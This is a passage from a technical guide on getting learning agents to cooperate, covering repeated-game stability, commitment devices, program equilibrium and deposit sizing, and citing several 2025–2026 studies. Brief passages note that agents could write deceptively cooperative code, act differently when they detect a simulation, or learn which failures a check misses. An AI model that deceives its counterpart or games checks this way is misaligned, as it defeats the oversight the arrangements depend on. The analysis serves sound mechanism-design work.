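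Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested inequity aversion in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the weights that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues. It failed to produce cooperation because the guilt weight, 0.05, was too small for the game's payoffs. Two cooperators get −1 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. That weight lowers the lone defector's 0 only to −0.15, which is still better than −1. It would have to exceed one third to make cooperating the better response to a cooperator.

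Altmann and colleagues' own method changes the incentive more directly. Each agent tells its neighbors its reward, and they reply with the difference between that reward and their own average. Both sides then adjust their rewards by that difference. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits. If A and B chose at the same moment, an agent that worked alone would get 10 and its idle partner −4, so working would be better whatever the other did. The method kept working when the researchers rescaled all the rewards during training, but it depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly.

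### Which kinds of cooperation learning can sustain

Geng and colleagues give a test for whether learning agents will keep to a given form of cooperation. The test applies to a rule that specifies what each agent does in every situation it can observe. For each situation, it compares the agent's discounted return from following the rule with its return from doing something else once and then going back to the rule. If following the rule is strictly better in every situation, learning brings the agents back to it after a small disturbance. The result covers both Q-learning with small learning rates and actor-critic learning. The test resembles the one for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, except that ties fail.

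Geng and colleagues apply this to a repeated donation game in which each agent remembers only the previous round. Always defecting passes the test at every discount factor. Three well-known ways to cooperate give different results:

- **Grim trigger** is stable if γ is above c/b.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** is stable if γ is above c/(b − c). An agent using it cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round, and defects if they did different things.
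- **Tit-for-tat** is never stable.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds for γ are 0.33 for grim trigger and 0.50 for win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift has the higher threshold because its punishment lasts only one round. An agent that defects saves 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when both agents defect instead of cooperating. Both then cooperate again, so defecting leaves the agent worse off if 2γ is more than 1.

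Tit-for-tat fails because a learning agent would stop retaliating. A tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on the agent's current move, so if γ is above c/b, the agent does best to cooperate even right after the partner has defected. Once the agent always cooperates, its partner can defect without being punished. The blue jays' programmed partner could not learn to stop retaliating.

These thresholds assume that agents almost never explore. Exploration narrows the range in which either strategy is stable. From the exact conditions that Geng and colleagues derive, the ranges for b = 3 and c = 1 are:

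| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger is stable for γ between | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 and 0.995 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 and 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 and 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 and 0.96 | 0.89 |

Agents can be too patient for grim trigger to work. After a defection, both agents are supposed to defect forever. But if they explore, each will occasionally cooperate by accident, and if both do so in the same round, cooperation resumes. A very patient agent would rather keep cooperating at a loss until that happens than carry out the threat. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this problem because it restores cooperation by itself, but it needs fairly low exploration. With these payoffs, no discount factor below 1 is high enough once ε passes about 0.23.

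In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that initially preferred to defect learned win-stay, lose-shift. The exploration rate had fallen to 0.01 by the end, and at that rate grim trigger is stable only up to a γ of about 0.985, which is below the 0.999 used in the simulations.

Win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that agents learn most reliably, sustains cooperation over shorter delays than grim trigger does. If the partner sees each choice at once but every benefit arrives k steps late, one round of mutual cooperation is worth γᵏb − c. Win-stay, lose-shift then sustains cooperation if γ(γᵏb − c) > c. At γ = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, the longest delay it allows is 3 steps, compared with 9 under grim trigger. A designer who relies on the grim-trigger limit may find that agents don't learn to cooperate even though cooperation is possible in theory.

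Always defecting is also stable, so agents that start there need some disturbance to switch to cooperation. In the simulations, the disturbance came from random noise in the batches of experience that agents use to update their estimates. Smaller batches are noisier. In a stag hunt where agents started out defecting, smaller batches led to faster switches to cooperation, while large batches, which usually make training steadier, kept the agents defecting.

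Changes in the environment can also provide some of the punishment for defection. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game in which each defector raises the risk that the environment degrades, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. Contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one. With γ close to 1, cooperating in both states is stable for groups of up to four. In larger groups, a single agent has too little influence on the environment for the threat of degradation to outweigh what the agent loses by contributing.

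### Cooperation that only looks learned

Optimistic agents that explore too little can settle into cooperating in a one-shot donation game, where defecting would give a higher payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, this false cooperation can appear at any exploration rate ε below 1 − √(c/b) ≈ 0.42.

This happens because each agent's estimates change at different speeds. While both agents prefer to cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so their estimates for it change slowly. When the estimate for defecting eventually overtakes the one for cooperating, both switch. They then defect often and get little from each other, so the estimate for defecting falls quickly until cooperation looks better again and they switch back. At ε = 0.1, according to the formula, cooperation has the higher estimate about 97% of the time, even though either agent would gain 1 by defecting in any round.

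With these payoffs, making the agents explore more can mislead a designer who is testing for false cooperation, because win-stay, lose-shift breaks down at an ε of 0.23 while false cooperation survives up to 0.42. It is safer to compare the payoffs directly by making one agent defect while the others keep their current policies, and measuring the defector's return.

### Losing cooperation after learning it

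Agents that have learned worthwhile cooperation may lose it if training continues. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) kept training agents that already cooperated and recorded how long the cooperation lasted. They counted it as lost after five failed checks in a row.

Hao and colleagues used two small games. In MinEx, two agents are each better at producing a different good and gain by specializing and trading. CleanUp-lite is a two-agent version of Cleanup. In both games, each agent's actor and critic shared the early layers of a neural network, so the critic's corrections could change layers that the agent's behavior depended on. Hao and colleagues compared this setup with one that blocked those corrections from the shared layers and one that had no critic.

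They also multiplied all rewards in training by a constant between 0.25 and 4. This leaves the game unchanged, since an agent that prefers 6 to 0 also prefers 24 to 0. But larger constants make the critic's errors larger. In one update, the critic's correction to the shared layers was about 12 times as large as the actor's at the original scale, and 56 times as large with rewards multiplied by 4.

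At that highest scale, the number of runs that lost cooperation depended on the game and the optimizer, the method that turns these corrections into changes to the network. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its correction, while Adam also adjusts the size of each parameter's change based on past corrections.

| Game and optimizer | Critic changes shared layers | Critic blocked from shared layers | No critic |
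|---|---|---|---|
| MinEx, Adam | 60 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| CleanUp-lite, gradient descent | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CleanUp-lite, Adam | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MinEx, gradient descent | None | None | None |

The MinEx results are the most informative, because Hao and colleagues had checked that each agent was better off cooperating. The agents still lost cooperation in half the runs at the original reward scale and in every run at four times that scale. A stronger incentive to cooperate didn't prevent this. When the critic could change the shared layers, 60 of 100 runs failed in the version with the widest margin in favor of cooperating, compared with 45 of 100 in the version with the narrowest.

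Blocking the critic helped in only two of the four combinations. In CleanUp-lite with Adam, even the agents without a critic stopped cooperating. Hao and colleagues don't report a similar check of the incentives in that game, so some of those agents may have learned that free-riding earns more reward. Whatever the cause, if agents will keep learning in use, a designer can't assume they will keep cooperating just because they were cooperating when training stopped.

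### When further training changes how a model cooperates

Training on other tasks can also affect cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. Every agent in a team learned from the same team score, whether or not it had helped. A shared score removes the incentive to free-ride during training but makes credit assignment harder. The teams' average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set still rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

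Zarov and colleagues then had versions of the model from different stages of training play several social dilemmas. In a public goods game without punishment, the agents' average contribution changed as follows:

| Training step | Share of endowment contributed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

The later versions still gave generously in the first round but contributed less in later rounds. From training step 150 on, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. This decline is expected when players know the game is about to end. When players could punish each other after contributing, they gave 94–97% throughout training.

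The model did not train on these games, so the results show how its behavior carried over from teamwork, not how agents learn a public goods game. Contributions did not fall steadily with more training, since they partly recovered toward the end.

In the stag hunt, six of the eight players had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while hare guaranteed a smaller payoff. A player earns more by choosing stag if enough others do, so the incentive to defect can't explain why the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not to self-interest. They seem to have become less willing to rely on each other. A penalty for defecting would help here mainly by making each agent more confident that the others would choose stag.

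### Deciding what to fix

When agents fail to cooperate, a designer needs to know whether they have failed to learn that cooperating would earn them more reward or have correctly learned that it wouldn't. The designer can test this directly by scripting or training the agents to cooperate, including how they respond to a defection. The designer then freezes all but one agent and trains that one to get as much reward as it can, repeating the test for each role because A and B face different choices.

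If the free agent can't do better than cooperate, the incentive is already right and the problem lies in learning, so adding a deposit would cost something and might not help. A is in this position when a program does B's job, because working is already worth 3.29 to A. In such cases, the designer can use updates that cover the whole delay, start training from cooperative behavior, or try smaller batches. If the agents learn to cooperate and then stop, the designer can check the reward scale, the optimizer and the critic's access to shared layers.

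Sometimes the free agent gains by defecting at the discount factor γ used in training but would lose by defecting at a higher one. With b = 3, c = 1 and a visible choice whose benefit is delayed by three steps, cooperation requires a γ of at least 0.76 under grim trigger and about 0.89 under win-stay, lose-shift. A designer who trains at 0.7 to speed up learning causes the problem and can fix it by raising γ. But the higher value has to reflect how much the agent's owner cares about later rewards and how likely the agents are to meet again. Otherwise, the agent learns to make sacrifices its owner wouldn't want.

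If defecting earns more reward however high γ is, as it does for B at step three, the incentive has to change. Cleanup has the same problem when some agents clean regardless of what the rest do. Hughes and colleagues compared agents that could clean with agents that couldn't, and found that agents earned more by staying in the orchard as long as enough others cleaned. An agent with perfect credit assignment would therefore leave the cleaning to the others, unless they stopped cleaning in response or a contract rewarded it for helping.

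## Choosing what kind of promise to make binding

If B gains by defecting no matter how patient it is, something has to bind it to cooperate. B could promise A that it will cooperate, or it could rule out one of its own actions. The two could also sign a promise that takes effect only if both sign, or show each other the programs they run. Each option requires more of the agents and of whoever enforces the arrangement than the one before, so a designer should use the least demanding one that works.

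Which kind of promise works depends largely on whether the agents act in turn, as A and B do in the original exchange, or at the same time, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs.

### A promise nobody enforces

B loses nothing by breaking its promise, so the promise is cheap talk, and learning doesn't change that. If A responds to promises by working, B learns to promise and then refuse, and A then learns that B's promises don't predict what B will do.

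People behave differently. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested promises in a game much like the exchange between A and B. The first player could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in. If the first went in, the second could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the first $12 five times out of six. Because the roll could fail, a first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the second had taken the $14. A selfish second player would take it, so the first should stay out.

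In some sessions, one of the players could send the other a written message beforehand:

| Who could send a message | First player went in | Second player chose to roll | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Second player | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| First player | 67% | 39% | 26% |

Messages helped when they came from the second player, who had something to promise. When staying out paid $7 instead of $5, these messages raised the share of pairs that cooperated from 8% to 31%.

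Of the second players who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Some of that gap is probably due to who chose to promise, since people who already meant to roll may have been more likely to say so. The comparison with sessions that had no messages avoids this problem.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt. The second player feels worse about taking the $14 if the first player was counting on a roll, which would give the first player $10 on average. If the second player thinks the first player is 80% sure of a roll, taking the money disappoints the first player by $8. The second player then rolls if each dollar of that disappointment feels at least as bad as losing 50 cents.

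*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because others expect them to or because they dislike breaking their word. In the experiment, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, and half the pairs were then broken up. Only the students who had to decide knew whether they had a new partner, and they could read what someone else had promised that partner. Students who had made a promise and kept their partner rolled, the cooperative choice, 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were moved to a new partner who had also been promised a roll did so 54% of the time, even though they thought the new partner expected it about as strongly. Their own promises mattered much more to them than other people's expectations.

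The wish to be consistent isn't enough to make people keep promises either. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2018) found that promises had no effect if the experimenters never delivered them. Promises that arrived after the other player had decided whether to trust had some effect, but less than promises that arrived in time. Fear of being judged by an onlooker doesn't seem to be why people keep promises, since *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind version of the original experiment produced statistically indistinguishable results.

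*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 measurements of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. Talking face to face raised it by 1.21 and written messages by 0.46. The effect of communication was stronger in larger groups.

Much of the effect of talking on cooperation may have little to do with promises. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The researchers attribute roughly 74% of the increase to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting on that judgment. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players who could send only a ready-made promise or nothing behaved much as players did without messages.

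An agent that learns only from its own reward has no guilt or dislike of breaking its word, and a partner can't read its face, so a designer shouldn't expect the human results to carry over. Unenforced messages can still help agents that have no reason to lie. In the stag hunt, an agent that plans to hunt hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by claiming it will hunt stag.

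### Binding only yourself

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1956 that giving up freedom of choice can make a bargainer stronger. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) give the example of a commitment to reject proposals, which can force concessions from an opponent who would otherwise have the advantage. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops gains in the same way, because the enemy knows the troops can't retreat.

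Giving up an option helps only if it changes what the other agent does. In the stag hunt, a binding promise by one hunter to hunt stag is enough, because the other hunter, seeing the promise, does best by hunting stag too.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because refusing to work is the best reply to whatever the other agent does. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies two-stage games in which agents first rule out some of their own strategies and then play with those that remain. If A and B do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that keeps both actions will refuse to work. An agent therefore works only if it has ruled out refusing, so the agents face the same dilemma when they choose what to rule out.

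*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) examines games in which actions lie on a scale, such as prices or tax rates. If both players commit to one exact action at the same time, the equilibria are the same as in the original game, because the players are only playing it earlier. They can do better if one commits to an exact action and the other keeps room to respond, so that one leads and the other follows. Even then, some other outcome would generally be better for both. Committing gradually over several rounds doesn't make any new outcomes possible.

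One-sided commitment is more useful when the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, because an agent can then commit to a rule that responds to the other's past moves. Renou shows that being able to commit can lead to efficient outcomes even when the number of rounds is fixed. Faíña-Medín, García-Jurado and Méndez-Naya (1998) find in *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that one player's commitment can sustain cooperation if the game is long enough.

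Suppose A and B will play exactly 100 rounds. Without a commitment, cooperation unravels backward from the last round and both get 0. If A binds itself to grim trigger for all 100 rounds, B does best to work for 99 rounds and defect in the final one. Ignoring discounting, A gains 6 in each of the first 99 rounds and loses 4 in the last, ending with 590, while B ends with 604.

B's binding promise to work if A has worked is also a rule of this kind. It is enough in the original exchange, even though the two meet only once, because B moves second. A doesn't have to bind itself. In any one-off exchange, the designer should therefore look first at the agent that moves last.

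A must be able to see that B has bound itself. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that an agent loses the advantage of moving first if the other observes its choice with even slight noise. Suppose A checks whether B is bound in a log that is wrong 1% of the time. If A is sure that B always binds itself, it will treat a reading of "not bound" as an error and work anyway. B then does better by not binding itself, so A can't be sure that B always will.

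In this example, the agents can recover most of the benefit by sometimes acting unpredictably. If we ignore discounting, there is an equilibrium in which B binds itself about 98.5% of the time and A works after 59% of the "not bound" readings. In about 98% of exchanges, B is bound and A works.

If B has always bound itself so far, A earns more by ignoring the log, just as an agent facing tit-for-tat earns more by not retaliating. A learning agent may therefore stop checking the log, and B can then learn to stop binding itself. To prevent this, a designer can make the check a fixed part of A's program.

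### Promising only if the other does too

When A and B choose at the same time, neither has an earlier action to respond to. Each would like to promise "I will if you will", but such promises can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

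The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents promise to match the other's action, they keep their promises whether both work or both refuse, so the promises don't determine which they do. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite of what the first does, they can't both keep their promises.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each promise depend on the other agent's promise instead of its action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired one, and is aggressive otherwise. Once both spouses have chosen, the lawyers' instructions determine the outcome.

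A and B could do the same with a conditional promise to work only if the other has made the same promise. Each can also stay unbound and either work or refuse. Their payoffs would be these, with A's first:

| | B promises conditionally | B works, unbound | B refuses, unbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A promises conditionally** | 6, 6 | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **A works, unbound** | −4, 10 | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
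| **A refuses, unbound** | 0, 0 | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B promises to work on the condition that A makes the same promise, A does best to make it, so mutual promises are an equilibrium. Promising is also safe, since it never leaves an agent worse off than refusing. But an agent that works without promising gets exploited, because the other agent has promised to work only if its partner makes the same promise.

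Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, as it is with contracts and mediators. Learning agents can escape it by exploring, though the learning signal is weak. Suppose B usually refuses but picks one of the three options at random on a tenth of its turns. B then promises about 3.3% of the time, and A gains an average of 0.2 per round by promising instead of refusing. A fee of more than 0.2 for making the promise would cancel this gain.

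Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, conditional promises can support any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hold its payoff down. The folk theorem for repeated games establishes the same range of payoffs, but only for agents who are patient enough. Conditional promises achieve it in a single round. The agents don't need to meet again, so the promises don't rely on the threat of lost future cooperation.

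Their construction works as follows:

1. Each agent submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The plan says what both agents will do and can be a lottery between several outcomes.
2. If the plans are identical, the device adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. It uses the result to draw an outcome from the lottery, and both agents must carry it out.
3. If the plans differ, or an agent has chosen not to submit one, both agents carry out their fallback actions.

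In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan can be that both work, with refusal as the fallback. The numbers matter when the agents need to share something they can't divide. Suppose two agents each want an item worth 10. If only one gives way, the other gets the item. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. A lottery that gives each an even chance of the item is worth 5 to each.

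Suppose A wins if the draw is 0.5 or less. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the draw is its fractional part, 0.3, and A gets the item. If either agent picks its number at random, every draw is equally likely whatever number the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery and they don't need an outsider to make the draw.

The theorem allows so many outcomes that agents may struggle to agree on one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they could also settle on a lottery in which both work 40% of the time and only B works the other 60%. A then gets 8.4 on average and B gets 0. This is still an equilibrium because B would also get 0 by refusing. Conditional commitment makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that it's fair, and agents can use the same devices to commit to threats as well as promises.

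Agents also fail to cooperate if they submit different plans. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and seller in a real estate office with many contracts to choose from. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, so they need to talk first. Cheap talk helps because neither gains by misleading the other about which contract they will sign.

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler procedure in their Markov Commitment Game. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself. Each agent then sees all the proposals and decides whether to accept the whole set. The proposals become binding only if everyone accepts. This avoids promises about promises, and agents don't have to reveal how they would act in other situations.

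So far, both agents have known all the payoffs. If A doesn't know whether the job costs B 4 or 12, it can't tell whether the exchange is worth making. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends conditional commitment to such cases by also letting agents reveal private information conditionally. In some of its examples, agents can then reach an efficient outcome that they couldn't reach if they could only reveal information unconditionally.

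### Showing the other agent your program

Conditional promises normally come from a list that both agents understand. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a more open arrangement called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

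The simplest cooperative program works if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 6. If one player submits anything else, their partner's program refuses, so the player gets at most 0.

But exact matching is brittle. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs refuse to cooperate, even though they would do the same thing in every case. This is a serious problem for agents with different owners, who are unlikely to write identical code.

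A program can instead try to prove how the other will behave. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe FairBot, a program from 2014 that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other. However, they do cooperate, for the following reason:

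1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The programs can prove this from their own code. In other words, they can prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove such a statement, it can also prove P itself.
5. P therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

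FairBots can cooperate even if their code looks different, because the proof is about what the programs do. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof of cooperation. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, whereas the flexible lawyer would exploit a spouse who cooperated without a lawyer.

Finding the proofs is difficult. No general method can determine how every possible program will behave, and a real program has to stop searching at some point. If it hasn't found a proof by then, it may defect against a partner that would have cooperated.

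Another approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy its action. If both programs always do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. The simulations do end if each program sometimes works without simulating the other, say 10% of the time. Eventually one of the nested simulations does this, and every program above it copies that action, so both agents work. This takes 10 nested runs on average.

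A program that always refuses can exploit this only a little. It gets the benefit of 10 in a tenth of games, for an average of 1, compared with 6 if it always cooperated. If the other program cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9p) − 4p, or 1 + 5p, so it does best by always cooperating. Lowering the chance of unconditional cooperation to 1% reduces exploitation further but raises the average number of runs to 100. The method also fails if a program can tell that it is in a simulation, since it could cooperate there and refuse in the real game.

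Program equilibrium has another limit when the players need a shared lottery. In Kalai and colleagues' variant of the game with the indivisible item, the programs in Tennenholtz's model randomize independently, so sometimes both fight or both give way. The best equal payoff is 3.125 each, compared with 5 under conditional promises with a joint lottery.

These methods also require code that another program can analyze. Most learning agents are neural networks, whose behavior depends on many numbers that are hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models write each agent's policy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a response, and revises it using the resulting rewards and tests of whether the code runs. This approach lacks the certainty of a proof, but a language model can recognize that two differently written programs do the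 same thing.

Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. These are useful tests of whether agents can understand and respond to each other's code, but they are weaker evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents in a coordination game want to match each other and have little reason to deceive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting, so it might write code that a language model misreads as cooperative.

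*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also used this idea, and Lin and colleagues credit it as the first work to use language models as approximate readers of code in this way. In those games, each model can see the other's full source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner relied mainly on the models' existing reasoning abilities, while Lin and colleagues repeatedly revised the programs using feedback.

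A program that clearly cooperates is no use as a promise if its owner can run a different one. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to prevent this. One is a cryptographic proof that an agent ran the program it committed to. In 2023, this was possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower to run on an ordinary processor. The other is to monitor agents and penalize those that break their commitments, which takes less computation but works poorly when a single breach can bring a very large gain.

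Owners may also have good reasons not to show their code. A program that negotiates prices might reveal the worst deal it would accept. Sun and colleagues note that a third party could inspect the program and vouch for it, but that party might take a bribe to lie. One-sided access is risky too. On some blockchains, the operators who put transactions in order can simulate other people's trades and profit by inserting their own just before them.

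### Matching the promise to the problem

A designer can start by asking who is tempted to defect and when. If the agents only need to coordinate, an unenforced message may be enough. If one agent is tempted after the other has acted, only the later agent needs a binding promise. If both are tempted and choose at the same time, each agent's promise must depend on the other's.

A designer can bind an agent to a fixed action only if somebody can control what the agent does. Otherwise, a deposit or payment may still work if somebody can tell whether the agent did what it promised. Publishing the agents' programs is most useful when they have no shared list of promises, but it requires the most disclosure.

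| Arrangement | What it binds | Who must consent | What must be observable | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced promise | Nothing | Nobody | The message | Nobody |
| One-sided promise by the agent that moves last | That agent's action | That agent | The promise before the other acts, then the other's action | A program or third party that controls the action |
| Deposit from the agent that moves last | That agent's payoff | That agent | The deposit and its terms, then whether the agent performs | Whoever holds the deposit |
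| Conditional promise | The actions of all who join | Every agent it binds | Which promise each agent has made | A program or third party that controls the actions |
| Reward contract | The agents' payoffs | Every party to the contract | The actions or results that trigger payments | Whoever transfers the payments |
| Published program | How the agent responds to other programs | Each program's owner | The code, and whether it is the code that runs | A cryptographic proof, or a monitor that can impose penalties |

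## Setting the size of a deposit, penalty or escrow

If somebody always noticed when B failed to work, a deposit slightly above 4 would be enough to make B work. Real checks miss some failures and penalize some honest work, so the deposit has to be larger. But if it is too large, B will refuse to post it.

A designer can put B's money at risk in three ways:

| Arrangement | Whose money | When the owner hands it over | What B loses by not performing |
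|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in escrow | A's | Before B performs | The payment |
| Performance deposit | B's | Before A performs | The deposit |
| Fine for breach | B's | After the breach | The fine, if anyone can collect it |

Deposits, penalties and escrow are all common outside AI. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) lists online marketplaces that hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and building contractors whose insurers back a performance bond. Each arrangement needs something the agent values, a way to check whether the agent performed, and a rule set in advance for who gets the money depending on the result.

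A fine ties up no money in advance, but somebody has to collect it afterward. If B's owner can shut B down and start a new agent, there may be nobody left to pay the fine, so with software agents it is usually safer to collect the money first.

In the exchange between A and B, A owes B a job rather than a payment. If that job produces a file, a third party can hold the file until B has worked, and B needs no deposit. B then waits three steps for its benefit of 10, which lowers the benefit's discounted value by 2.71 at γ = 0.9. If A's job benefits B immediately, like harvesting B's corn, the third party has nothing to hold, so B has to post a deposit.

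### The smallest deposit that works

Suppose B has posted a deposit D, and working costs it c. If B doesn't work, the check reports a failure with probability p. If B does work, the check wrongly reports a failure with probability q. B loses the deposit whenever the check reports a failure.

Working therefore costs B c + qD on average, and refusing costs it pD. B works if c + qD is no more than pD, which gives

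**(p − q)·D ≥ c**.

With c = 4, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the deposit must be at least 4/0.7 ≈ 5.71. The formula uses the difference between p and q because that is how much B's choice changes its chance of losing the deposit. The same formula works for a payment in escrow, with the payment in place of D. For a fine, D is the fine multiplied by the chance of collecting it.

The formula assumes that B gets its deposit back as soon as it has worked. If checking the work delays the refund by two steps, B multiplies the deposit by 0.81 when it decides whether to work, and the minimum deposit rises to 7.05.

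A designer can estimate p and q by running the check on jobs whose quality is already known. With 100 good jobs and 100 failed ones, the estimate of p − q has a standard error of about 0.05. To be safe, the designer could assume the difference is 0.6 instead of 0.7 and set the deposit at 6.67. A learning agent may also discover which failures the check misses. This would lower p during training, so the designer would have to measure it again.

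At the minimum deposit, working and refusing also give B the same average payoff, so B has no difference to learn from. At a deposit of 5.86, working is better by only 0.1 on average. B sometimes keeps the deposit after refusing and sometimes loses it after working, so it would need about 3,430 samples of each action for that difference to be twice its standard error. At 7.14, working is better by 1 on average, and B needs only about 51 samples of each.

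### The largest deposit B will accept

B must pay the deposit before A works and gets it back three steps later. At γ = 0.9, locking up 5.71 for three steps costs B 5.71 × (1 − 0.729) = 1.55. B also expects to lose the deposit wrongly a tenth of the time, which costs another 0.42 in present value. The exchange is worth 7.08 to B without the deposit and 5.12 with it, so B still joins.

With other error rates, the smallest deposits and their costs would be:

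| Failures caught | Honest work penalized | Smallest deposit | Cost of locking it up | Expected wrongful loss | B's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 1.08 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 80% | 10% | 5.71 | 1.55 | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| 60% | 10% | 8.00 | 2.17 | 0.58 | 4.33 |
| 30% | 10% | 20.00 | 5.42 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 30% | 20.00 | 5.42 | 4.37 | −2.71 |

A check that misses most failures can still be good enough, as long as it rarely penalizes honest work. The required deposit is the same in the last two rows, but B joins only when the false alarm rate is 10%. At that rate, B would accept a deposit of up to about 20.6.

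### Agents that can't afford the deposit

If B doesn't have 5.71 to hand over, it can pay in installments, provided the two deal with each other repeatedly. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a known last round, where cooperation normally unravels. After each round, every player may give a set sum to a neutral intermediary, which returns the money at the end unless somebody has deviated. The players pay voluntarily, because cooperation stops if they don't. Only the intermediary has to make a commitment, which is to follow a refund rule fixed before play begins.

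Suppose A and B choose at the same moment in each of 100 rounds, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier. It is enough for each to deposit slightly more than 4 after round 99:

1. In round 100, an agent that defects gains 4 but loses its deposit, so it cooperates.
2. After round 99, paying the deposit costs 4 and brings 0.9 × (6 + 4) = 9, while not paying brings nothing. Paying therefore leaves the agent 5 better off.
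3. In round 99, an agent that defects gains 4 but loses that 5, so it cooperates. In earlier rounds it has even more to lose.

Locking up 4 for this one round costs each agent 0.4. Posting it before round 1 would have cost each of them almost the whole 4 in present value, because of the long wait. An agent that can't pay 4 at once could pay 1 after each of rounds 96 to 99.

Salizzoni and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of scheme can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it would get in its worst equilibrium of the one-round game, provided the game is long enough and the players are patient enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two or three rounds can be enough. The total deposit can grow with the length of the game while its present-value cost stays bounded.

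Installments don't help B in a single exchange, because it has no future rounds to lose once A has worked.

Splitting the exchange into ten equal pieces would also cut the deposit to 0.57, and B could reuse the same deposit for each piece. But somebody would then have to check B's work ten times. If each check costs 0.3, that uses up 3 of the 12 that the exchange is worth to the pair before discounting.

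B's owner or an insurer could also post the deposit. The designer then has to subtract any forfeited deposit from B's reward during training. If only the owner or insurer bears the loss, B learns that refusing to work carries no penalty.

### False complaints, bribes and results nobody can check

Paying a forfeited deposit to A compensates A when B has cheated. But if the check relies on A's word, A can also earn 5.71 by complaining about honest work. A then complains whatever B does, so p and q both approach 1 and the deposit gives B no reason to work.

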